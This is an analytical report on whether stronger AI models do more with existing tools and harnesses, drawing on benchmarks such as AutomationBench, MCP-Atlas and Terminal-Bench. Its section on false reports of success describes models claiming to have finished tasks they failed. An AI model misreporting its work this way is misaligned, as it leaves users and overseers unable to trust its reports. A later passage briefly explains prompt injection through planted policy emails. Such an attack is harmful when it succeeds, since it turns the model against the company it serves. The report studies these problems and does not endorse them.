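In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably a model could combine tools. They wrote almost 5,000 workplace scenarios for nine occupations. Each scenario combined three pairs, each made up of a recorded task and a suitable MCP server. They gave the scenarios to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 4.08 out of 5 on average for following the intended sequence of steps, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Kimi also simulated the tools' replies, so the experiment tests the model's ability to combine tools, not the tools themselves.

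The gaps between occupations are harder to dismiss. Many of the occupations without tools probably involve little computer work, so an MCP server would have little to connect to. Others use software that no public server covers. Somerstep and colleagues found that servers on Smithery covered at most 33% of the workplace software in O*NET, and they particularly wanted better tools for editing PDFs and slides.

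None of these studies could include the servers that companies build for their own internal systems. Cohere suspects that such servers often handle the back-office processes that O*NET describes, so it treats the 2.6% as a minimum. Counting private servers could only increase the number of tasks with a tool, but it would raise the percentage only if private tools were more likely than public ones to do a whole task. The number of tasks matters more for the claim about delay. A company that replaces the model in its internal assistant gives the new model all of the private tools too, and nobody outside the company can count them.

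### From reading to acting

Stein divided tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that take actions. Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%, but 27% is the better figure because Stein's paper uses it in the abstract, results and conclusion.

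The 65% measures which tools people install, not what models do with them. Without records of tool calls, Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloading a server with two action tools and eight reading tools would add two uses to the action total and eight to the reading total, even if the model only ever called one tool. The downloads also leave out hosted servers and the ready-made connections in products such as ChatGPT, so they mostly show what developers are trying out.

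Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, has published figures for actual calls to its hosted server. Over a million people use the server each month, and their agents make more than five million calls every working day. Nearly a third of these calls write something, such as a new work item or a changed status, so agents make roughly 1.6 million changes a working day through this one server. Atlassian is promoting its product here, and it doesn't report how many changes were useful or correct. Because the server is hosted, it appears in neither Stein's downloads nor Afsar's sample.

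The figures of a third and 65% are compatible because a model often has to read several things before it changes one. Even a model with many action tools may therefore spend most of its calls reading.

### Which actions are well supplied

Programming and other computing work has by far the most tools. It accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's collection, and servers mainly for this work receive 90% of the downloads. Tang and colleagues put software development at only 15% of tools and conclude that MCP has spread beyond it. Much of the difference arises because Stein's category includes designing, running and maintaining any kind of IT system, whereas Tang and colleagues count infrastructure, data, security, the web and AI separately.

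Existing tools also cover common office actions well. Someone published a Google Calendar server on GitHub on December 5, 2024, ten days after MCP's release. Anthropic added ready-made calendar tools to its assistant in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. There are several tools each for sending email, editing documents and updating project records. Nearly half of Atlassian's users (44%) are outside software teams, which suggests these actions are no longer mainly for programmers.

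Payments are a newer area of growth. Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The Institute's summary reports a rise from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026. Many of the tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. A language model identified the payment servers, and human reviewers agreed with it 83% of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain but the growth is clear. The counts don't show how much money the tools move.

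Fields outside computing have far fewer tools. Stein assigned about 17,500 servers to occupational groups, of which computing and mathematics had 11,652, legal work had 31 and construction had eight. Even where tools exist for high-stakes jobs, they tend to support the less consequential parts. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Few tools delete records, manage users or change security settings, at least among the official servers that Mastouri and colleagues examined.

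General-purpose tools fill some of these gaps. A tool that controls a browser can fill in any web form that a person could, even if no one has built an MCP server for the service behind it. Such tools drove most of the rise in action tools that Stein measured. General-purpose tools of all kinds, including those that run code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. Any list of missing tools is therefore less reassuring, because a model may not need the dedicated tool.

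Premise 2 is therefore strongest for a new model that is better at programming, because it would have plenty of suitable tools on its first day. A new model with better medical judgement would have tools for processing scans but few for prescribing, unless a hospital had already given its assistant a browser signed in to the prescribing system. A model better at planning building repairs could order the materials, but somebody would still have to do the repairs.

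## How much more a stronger model does with the same tools

Premise 3 is that a stronger model does more with existing tools, without any changes to them. To test this, researchers can give different models the same tools and tasks and count the tasks each model completes. Two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) come close to this test. On AutomationBench, where models change business records, the best score rose from 10% in April 2026 to 56% in November. The premise looks true for office work that spans several applications, but a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how much more it will do.

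### How AutomationBench works

Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, based AutomationBench on work that its customers had tried to automate. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes 47 simulated applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases, which together accept about 500 kinds of request.

The model gets two tools. Search takes keywords and returns the five closest matches from the applications' documentation. Execute sends a request to one of the applications, in the format the real application uses, and returns the answer or an error. To move a meeting, the model must therefore first find out which request does that and what fields it needs. Each task starts with a single message, after which the model works for up to 50 steps and can't ask questions.

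When the model stops, a program inspects the records in the simulated applications and ignores whatever the model wrote about its work. The model gets credit only if every check passes.

In one example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a company has just closed its "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". The model has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. It also has to confirm the customer's tier, convert the price to dollars and look for open support cases.

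The customer database contains deals with Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The Meridian Corp deal is worth €120,000. One spreadsheet lists exchange rates of 1.10 from January 10 and 1.30 from January 25, so the correct value is €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. A second spreadsheet lists the customer as Mid-Market in December and Enterprise in January. The model has to find the routing policy in an email. Under this policy, news of an Enterprise deal goes to the executive team, and also to the support escalation team if the customer has an urgent open case. Meridian Corp has such a case, but it is filed under its parent company.

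The program makes six checks. The right deal must show as won, and both teams must have received an email with the correct details. The other three checks require that three other teams received no notice, so a model can't pass by emailing everyone. A model that overlooked only the parent company would pass five checks and score zero.

Weak models could already operate these tools. When Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which requests to use, but not the values to put in them, even small models scored roughly 80% to 100%. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, Anthropic's small model Haiku scored 97%. The main tasks are hard mostly because the model has to find the right information and follow all the rules, which a better model might do without any change to the tools.

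### From a tenth of the tasks to over half

| Model | Date in 2026 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 9.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 17.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Early November | 53.9% |
| Leading model | Late November | 56.3% |

The April score comes from Shepard and Salimans, the June and September scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last score was the highest on Zapier's leaderboard on November 23. It probably belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which led or tied for the lead in four of the six business domains. On December 4, the best scores by domain ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

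Opus 4.7 used $1.80 of computing per task in April, and the November leader used slightly less, $1.69. Because the November leader also completed a larger share of tasks, the cost per completed task fell from about $18 to about $3.

These scores seem to be comparable, at least from the summer onwards. Zapier keeps a private set of tasks for its leaderboard and publishes another 600 for research. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports an independent run in July on the private set's 657 tasks. The November scores fit that total, since 56.32% is 370 tasks out of 657. Claude Fable 5.1 also scores 31.4% in all three of OpenAI's September table, Anthropic's November table and Zapier's current leaderboard.

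The April score is harder to compare with later ones. The leaderboard is now at version 1.0.6, so Zapier has presumably made several small revisions, and correcting faulty tasks could have raised later scores. Such corrections are unlikely to explain much of the rise. Even without the April score, the best score tripled between June and November.

Scores from outside the leaderboard need more care. According to Tabbit's summary of Moonshot AI's technical report, the company tested its Kimi K3 model on the 600 public tasks, which are easier because they lack some of the difficulties Zapier added to the private ones. *Liquid AI*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, reports that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 41.29, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. That score probably comes from different tasks or a more lenient measure.

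Better tools helped too, but much less than better models. When Shepard and Salimans gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the tools each task needed, in an easier-to-use form, its score rose from 9.6% to 14.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% with the original search and execute tools.

### General ability is a poor guide

Judging by OpenAI's own table, a model's overall ability doesn't reliably predict how much it can do with tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. Yet Astra completed 41.4% of the AutomationBench tasks and Sol only 18.1%. Fable 5.1 scored higher than both on the index, at 65.7, but completed fewer tasks than Astra. Its safeguards passed parts of some tasks to a weaker model, which may have reduced the number it completed.

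Gemini 4 Neon is another example. It came third on a later version of the index but first on Artificial Analysis' own version of AutomationBench, according to the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

APEX-Agents, another test of professional work, shows similar reversals, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*. Fable 5 beat the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash in corporate law, by 40.9% to 36.4%, but lost to it in investment banking, by 47.7% to 57.0%, and in management consulting, by 46.4% to 55.5%.

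Premise 3 is therefore safer if "stronger" means stronger at this kind of work.

### How a small gain per step can look like a jump

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The probability of completing the task is then pⁿ. For 20 steps:

| Reliability per step | Probability of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
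| 99% | 82% |

On a 20-step task, raising reliability per step from 90% to 97% makes a model more than four times as likely to finish. Twenty steps is a reasonable assumption because models averaged between 13 and 25 turns per task in July. With that number of steps, the rise in success rate from 9.9% in April to 56.3% in November would correspond to reliability per step increasing from about 89% to 97%.

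How sudden the improvement looks also depends on what one measures. Artificial Analysis divided the benchmark's nearly 12,000 checks into objectives, which the model has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives the results for late November, which the table compares with those for Fable 5 in the summer:

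| Measure | Claude Fable 5 | Best model in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed | 73% | 94% |
| Objectives completed without breaking guardrails | 48.6% | 79.3% |
| Whole tasks completed | 17.4% | 56.3% |

The share of objectives completed rose by less than a third, while the share of whole tasks completed more than tripled. The whole-task share is the better measure for work like paying a supplier, where any error can spoil the result. For a draft that a person will check and finish, the share of objectives may be more informative.

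The independence assumption is only a rough approximation. The July figures imply that an average task has about ten objectives (Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 7.4 per task, and its overall rate was probably close to Fable 5's 73%). If Fable 5 had a 73% chance of meeting each of ten independent objectives, it would complete all ten only 4% of the time. It actually completed all objectives in 17% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

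One reason to expect this is that some tasks are easier than others. Another is that one mistake can cause more. *Introducing AutomationBench* (Clifton, 2026) describes chains of steps "where a wrong call cascades". In the Meridian task, a model that reads the wrong tier will then write to the wrong team. But a model that sends a faulty request gets an error message and can try again.

The steps also differ in difficulty. Since hints helped small models so much, most of the risk of failure may lie in a few steps where the model has to find something. If a task had just three hard steps and the others never failed, the rise in completed tasks from 9.9% to 56.3% would mean a large gain in ability, with reliability on the hard steps going from 46% to 83%. A modest gain per step could have produced the same rise, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that it did.

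Failed attempts also affect other systems, as when emails went to the wrong team. In April, Opus 4.7 made about 30 tool calls per task and completed a tenth of the tasks. In July, Opus 4.8 made 35 calls per task. The newest models are better mainly because they get more of their actions right, so the total amount they do may rise mostly because people give them more work.

### False reports of success

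People can safely give a model more work only if they know when it has failed. Shepard and Salimans found that models usually reported success when they had failed. Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. For example, a model might process only some of the emails in a list of twelve, then write a summary as if it had processed them all.

Those percentages understate the problem for a user, because failures were so common. If Opus 4.7 also reported success on every task it completed, it would have reported success on 9.9% + 0.72 × 90.1% = 74.8% of all tasks, and only about one in eight of those reports would have been true.

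Zapier has not updated its April figures for false reports. If the November leader reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, more than a third of its reports of success would be false. That estimate could be too pessimistic, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities and access. But a model could improve at that and still be wrong about whether it had finished a job.

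### MCP-Atlas

In AutomationBench, models send requests directly to simulated APIs instead of using MCP. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, uses real MCP servers. People wrote its 1,000 tasks for 36 servers with 220 tools. Each task usually takes three to six calls. The model gets between 10 and 25 tools per task, including several plausible ones it doesn't need, and the request never names any of them.

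In one task, a user wanted the abstract of a research paper and the date and location of their most engaging advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the wrong place and gave up. GPT-5 found the campaign data in the note-taking app Notion and noticed that three campaigns were tied.

Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer against a list of facts it should contain. An answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers 78% of the time, so individual verdicts are somewhat unreliable. The ranking of models stayed the same when Bandi and colleagues moved the threshold to 65% or 85%.

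In an early table from Scale AI, GPT-4o passed 7.2% of tasks, GPT-5 passed 44.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%. By late October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 led Scale AI's page with 88.1% and 87.2%, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

Some of this rise came from a change of method. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, let models retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 scored 69.8% under the new rules, so the like-for-like improvement since then is about 18 points, not the 26 suggested by the published figures. GPT-4o has no score under the new rules and might also have done better under them.

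Laboratories also run the test in their own ways. According to Tabbit's summary, Moonshot used only the 500 public tasks, a limit of 100 turns and a newer judge. Scale AI gives scores on both the public tasks and the full set for 20 models, which averaged about 3 points higher on the public tasks. Because the full set includes the public tasks, the gap between the public and private halves is about 6 points. The public half may just be easier. Training on the public tasks is probably not the main reason for the gap, since OpenAI's o3-pro came out before the benchmark existed and shows a gap of almost 9 points.

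MCP-Atlas supports Premise 3, but mostly for finding and combining information, because many of its tasks involve looking things up and the judge sees only the model's final answer. AutomationBench is better evidence about action tools.

### How far the results apply to real work

The tasks in AutomationBench are harder than typical office work, and the way they were chosen exaggerates the improvement. Shepard and Salimans generated them with the help of leading models, tested what those models did poorly on, and added more of it, so the April scores were low partly by design. A company whose jobs resemble the simple tasks on which Haiku scored 97% would have had little to gain from later models. The rise from 10% to 56% probably applies to the most complicated jobs, which people had not yet managed to automate.

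The applications are also simulated. The models don't have to sign in, and no server is ever down. When Afsar tried to start registered servers, fewer than half worked. A real company might therefore see every model complete fewer tasks, but it is less clear that the difference between models would shrink. MCP-Atlas, which uses real servers, shows a similar upward trend.

Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. Zapier's public tasks can be used for training, and the benchmark offers partial credit, which suits training. The makers of a small model report on FriendliAI, a model-hosting service, that 35 training steps in a similar simulated business raised its score from 3% to 7%. They used only 60 tasks, so the model went from completing roughly two tasks to four, but the result suggests that such training may help.

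If models have learned to use Salesforce's API by practising on a simulation of it, they should be better at using the real one. In that case, Premise 3 holds for Salesforce. But they may be no better with an obscure accounting program that no developer thought to simulate. Some evidence suggests broader improvement. In Anthropic's table, the score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

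A larger gap is that nobody in the simulated company is trying to deceive the model. The records contain decoys, but they don't adapt. The task also tells the model to follow the company's policy documents. Shepard and Salimans included this instruction because otherwise obeying a policy found in an email would look much like falling for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A model in a real office has to decide for itself whether an email about a new payment policy came from someone with the authority to set one, and a high AutomationBench score is weak evidence that it will decide correctly.

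Companies also need a model to succeed repeatedly at the same job. Zapier runs each task only once. A model's total score usually varies by less than 1% between runs, but it could be completing different tasks each time. Researchers at Princeton measure consistency separately from accuracy. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, accuracy rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. A new model might therefore complete a difficult job for the first time well before anyone can depend on it to do that job every week.

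### What happens on the day of release

Zapier tests every major new model on AutomationBench when it comes out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and by the next day it already ranked third, according to *What is Claude Mythos?* (Guinness, 2026). It completed 51.4% of the tasks, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1. That is about 130 more tasks with the same two tools, and nobody had to modify the 47 applications first.

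This is good evidence that a new model's extra ability can turn into completed work within a day when someone has already built the harness and given the model full access, as Zapier had. The test doesn't include the time a company would need to take those two steps.

The gain also varies a lot from one release to the next. On Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark in July, Fable 5 scored 48.6% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 48.5%, although Fable 5's safeguards had routed some of its tasks to Opus. It can also be hard to predict which kinds of work will improve. In July, models completed about a third of the objectives in finance, the hardest domain, and around 60% in support. By December, the best score for whole tasks was 65% in finance and only 46% in support. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the July ones are averages over many models and the December ones are for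 the best model. Still, a company that used the July results to guess which jobs the next models would take over might well have prepared the wrong department for the change.

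## How much connecting and adjusting a new model needs

Zapier could test Claude Fable 5.2 within a day because its harness was ready. Other companies can move that fast only if Premise 4 is true and little around the model needs rebuilding. The premise holds for most combinations of model and harness that researchers have tried, but most of those tests were on programming. The exceptions can be large, but some come from a small fault that probably takes longer to find than to fix. MCP only partly explains fast integration, because a capable model with a command line can use many services without it.

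### What might have to change

Suppose a company puts a new model into its scheduling assistant. The calendar connection stays the same, but the instructions may still include warnings about mistakes that only the old model made. The harness also has limits that may no longer fit, such as how long one output can be, how long a command can run, and how long the conversation can get before the harness shortens it. After any changes, somebody has to test the assistant again.

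An ideal experiment would put a new model into an old harness and measure how much the model's performance improved after engineers adjusted the harness. Most researchers have instead run the same model in several harnesses. Their results are still useful, because if the choice of harness makes little difference, a harness built for last year's model will probably suit this year's too.

### Changing the harness and changing nothing

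A model that attempts the same tasks twice rarely gets exactly the same ones right, so a difference between two harnesses may be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much luck to expect. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, longer instructions, and automatic shortening of the conversation. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in open-source software. On the 45 hardest tasks, a new harness changed no more results than a second run did:

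| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Each of the three harnesses did best with two of the seven models, and two tied for first with the remaining model. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

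In one of their smaller checks, which comes close to the ideal experiment, they ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code. Its score on the 45 hard tasks was within one task of its score in the current version. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model. If a year of work on a harness adds so little, a new model can start in the old one without losing much.

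One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, whose success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The model sometimes wrote more than the harness allowed in one output. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode doesn't, and 34 attempts ended that way, all but one of them in failure. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this could still be chance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other on the larger set.

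Costs varied more than scores between harnesses. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and had no detectable advantage. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was less than 10%. A company that changes only the model may therefore get an unexpectedly high bill before it notices any loss of quality.

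A set of 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time, so the study could have missed moderate effects. The models also worked offline, so the study didn't test connections to outside services. Liu and Han did test one model on a larger set of 400 spreadsheet tasks, where the three harnesses scored within 2 points of one another.

### Models matter more than harnesses

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 1,500 tasks from 55 fields, many of them based on projects that professionals had already completed. Scores for twelve models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8 points, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only up to 4.9 points across five harnesses and Claude Opus 4.7's by up to 7.2 points across three.

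The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's importance, since twelve of anything will usually cover a wider range than five. If scores follow a normal distribution, correcting for this reduces the ratio from 3.4 to about 2.5. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so part of the 4.9 points is probably luck.

*Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a less reassuring result from another benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, where changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Connecting a harness properly can matter a great deal, but a company does that work when it builds an application and doesn't have to repeat it for each new model.

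Stronger models may also need less help from the harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On repairs to existing software, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular, with OpenCode barely helping the weakest model, helping the middle ones most, and leading by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

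Hu and colleagues found the opposite on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, in which a model must write an entire program from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better in the more elaborate harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. A company with a simple harness would therefore immediately get nearly all of a new model's ability to fix faults, but might miss some of its ability on larger projects until somebody improved the harness.

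*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when it tested harnesses tuned to particular kinds of work. On tasks across several simulated applications, the work most like moving a meeting, tuning raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 75.0% to 91.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% in a plain harness and 94.6% in the tuned one, a difference of one scenario out of 56. But on a chemistry task that involved working out what ingredients could produce a given molecule, tuning raised Sol's score from 50% to 66%. The tuned harnesses contained notes and reusable procedures as well as tools, so they may have supplied specialist knowledge that even the stronger model lacked.

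### Pairs that work badly together

The strongest evidence against Premise 4 involves two leading models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran them on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
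| The model developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Claude completed 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra did best in Pi. A company that had built its agent on Pi and tested only GPT-6 Astra would have badly underestimated Claude. Li and colleagues scored one run per task, so unlike Liu and Han, they did not measure how much results vary by chance, but a gap of 17 tasks is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

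Mundane failures are part of the explanation. Pi doesn't limit how long a command can run unless the model sets a limit, and across two benchmarks 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem because it sets a time limit on most commands. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept requesting an edit without including the new text. An engineer could add a default time limit to Pi in minutes, but would first have to run the new model on realistic work and read the failures.

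Li and colleagues' tasks could take up to eight hours, which gives a fault in the harness more chances to ruin a run. This may be why they found larger effects than Liu and Han. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 52,168 runs. Even with four repetitions, the ranking of harnesses depended on the model and the benchmark.

Small models with narrow training can lose even more. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) took open-weight models fine-tuned for programming and moved them between harnesses. One fell from 49.7% in OpenHands, where its training examples came from, to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool requests. MCP would not have prevented the second failure, since it doesn't cover the format of a model's output.

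Thangarajah and colleagues blame the further training, because the original models varied by fewer points. But one of the originals, Qwen3-32B, lost a larger share of its score. It fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a loss of 72%, compared with 59% for the further-trained model that fell to 20.4%. Mini-SWE-agent may simply be hard for small models to use.

Leading developers also train their models to work in harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend towards training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which harnesses used to organize for them. This could tie each model to its developer's own harness, but there is little sign of that yet. GPT-6 Astra did not do best in OpenAI's Codex on any of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, while Claude did best in Claude Code on two of them.

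### Old instructions and crowded tool lists

Instructions that helped an old model can hold back a new one. If the old scheduling model often failed to check for conflicts, its programmers might have added an instruction to read every attendee's calendar before each change. A better model would follow the same instruction and waste dozens of calls on a simple request. OpenAI's advice to developers, quoted in Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, recommends adding examples to instructions but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse. Developers can delete a paragraph of instructions quickly, but they need to run tests to find out which paragraphs have become harmful.

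Microsoft's 2025 article is mainly about tools that interfere with one another. For example, a browser, a command line and GitHub's MCP server each work properly alone, but an agent with all three has three ways to work on the same code. If it switches to another branch (a parallel version of the code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the agent may lose track of which version it is editing.

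Long lists of tools can also reduce some models' performance, by up to 85% according to a finding Microsoft cites, and OpenAI recommended fewer than 20 tools at a time. At the time of the survey, GitHub's server had 91 tools and the Playwright server, which controls a browser, had 29, so connecting both gave a model 120. Microsoft examined 1,470 servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including 32 called "search". Some tools also returned too much text. The worst averaged 557,766 tokens per call, more than GPT-5 could read at once.

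These problems come more from the collection of tools than from the model, so a new model usually faces them too but doesn't make them worse. It may handle them better, as Microsoft expected later generations to do. A harness can also hide most of the tool list behind a search tool, as AutomationBench does.

Servers that supply their own instructions, introduced in November 2026, may reduce the work of adjustment. Without such instructions, each application's programmers have to work out how a service's tools work together and explain it to the model. If the calendar company writes that explanation once and its server sends it with the tools, every connected application can use it, and the company can correct it for all of them at once. But every model gets the same text, because the server can't tell them apart. Instructions detailed enough for a weak model may then be too prescriptive for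 a strong one, and the application's programmers may not be able to edit them.

### Devin on launch day

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, reports that it integrated GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched. Cognition has an interest in seeming fast, but the claim is plausible because Devin already had its tools, harness and customers.

The launch date doesn't show how long the integration took. Model developers often let selected partners try a model before release, so a partner may have spent weeks on the work during the release delay and still be ready on launch day. A smaller company without early access might need a similar amount of work but could start only on launch day.

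### Doing the same work without MCP

Researchers can measure how much MCP contributes by giving a model the same tasks with and without MCP tools. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, using 729 office tasks on three business platforms. ServiceNow, where they work, manages IT support; GitLab manages software projects; and ERPNext handles business records such as invoices and sales orders.

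Four models attempted every task with each of three types of agent. The first used an existing open-source MCP server for each platform. The second operated the platform's website through a browser. The third, the terminal agent, had a command line and file storage, and wrote its own requests to the platform's API. A program then checked the platform's records to see whether the agent had completed the task. Bechard and colleagues later gave two of the models a fourth option, a single tool that could send any request to the API.

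| What the agent used | Tasks completed, by model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server with ready-made tools | 32.9–39.2% | $0.11–0.58 |
| Browser | 68.9–79.9% | $0.43–3.97 |
| Command line | 72.7–78.7% | $0.09–1.22 |
| One general API tool (two models) | 73.5–79.2% | $0.15–0.25 |

One task was to order an iPad. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the company's catalogue, but the server had no tool for placing an order, so the agent filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent got several requests wrong, read the error messages, tried other addresses and eventually placed the order.

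Missing tools explain much of the gap. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, yet 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required something none of them could do. On the 444 tasks that every agent could possibly complete, the MCP agents completed 52–60% and the terminal agents 73–79%. Even suitable tools often lacked fields the task required. A tool for creating a support record might accept a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens.

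The experiment shows that a capable model can do better with broad access than with a long list of narrow tools, but it doesn't show that MCP makes models worse. A single general tool did as well as the command line, and an MCP server could offer that tool. The browser agents also did well, and they reached their browser through an MCP server. Companies might have built better servers than the open-source ones that Bechard and colleagues tested.

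A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents one job on GitHub, which included finding a reported fault, applying a fix and submitting it for review. They used seven harnesses. In the two that don't support MCP, agents completed every run with ordinary command-line programs. Even a model small enough to run on one workstation finished the job in every harness they tried it in.

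The two harnesses without MCP were also 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five. None of the runs compared had an MCP server connected, so the saving came from the simpler harness, not from avoiding the protocol. When Alier Forment and colleagues compared runs with and without MCP in the same harness, the cost ratio varied too much to support any general claim, from 0.43 to 29. Failures were equally common with and without MCP.

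Both experiments give the command line one advantage, because GitHub and GitLab are popular services and models have probably seen many examples of their commands during training. AutomationBench is a harder test, and the leading models complete over half of its tasks without MCP.

Computer use, in which a model operates a screen as a person would, needs neither an MCP server nor an API for each service. Bechard and colleagues' browser agents did about as well as their terminal agents, but usually at several times the cost. With Claude Opus 4.6 on ERPNext, a task cost $6.49 in the browser and $0.72 on the command line. The browser still worked better for some tasks. An administrator's browser agent could act as another user in two clicks, while the terminal agent failed every time because it never worked out how to reproduce the browser's session. Some drag-and-drop editors have no public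 API, so a model may only be able to use them through the screen.

### AI that builds its own connections

Better models also make it quicker to write a connection, whether or not it follows a standard. AI's share in writing new MCP servers rose from 6% to 55% in a year. Much of this work is routine, since many servers just wrap an existing API. If every application needed its own connection to every service, AI could write many of those connections too, but people would have to maintain far more of them.

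Agents can also record what they learn about a service. Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent keep notes as it worked through the tasks, and the agent wrote 38 files. In one, it recorded that an ERPNext field means the opposite of what its name suggests. The notes reduced the average cost of a ServiceNow task by 44% and raised the share of tasks completed by 3.4 points. On ERPNext, which was less familiar to the model, the share rose by 5.3 points. A new model could presumably use its predecessor's notes from the start instead of rediscovering the same problems.

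### What a standard still adds

MCP makes services easier to discover. A terminal agent has to learn from training or documentation that an API exists and how to use it. An MCP server's tool list supplies that knowledge. The list is probably most useful for a company's internal systems, which no model will have seen in training.

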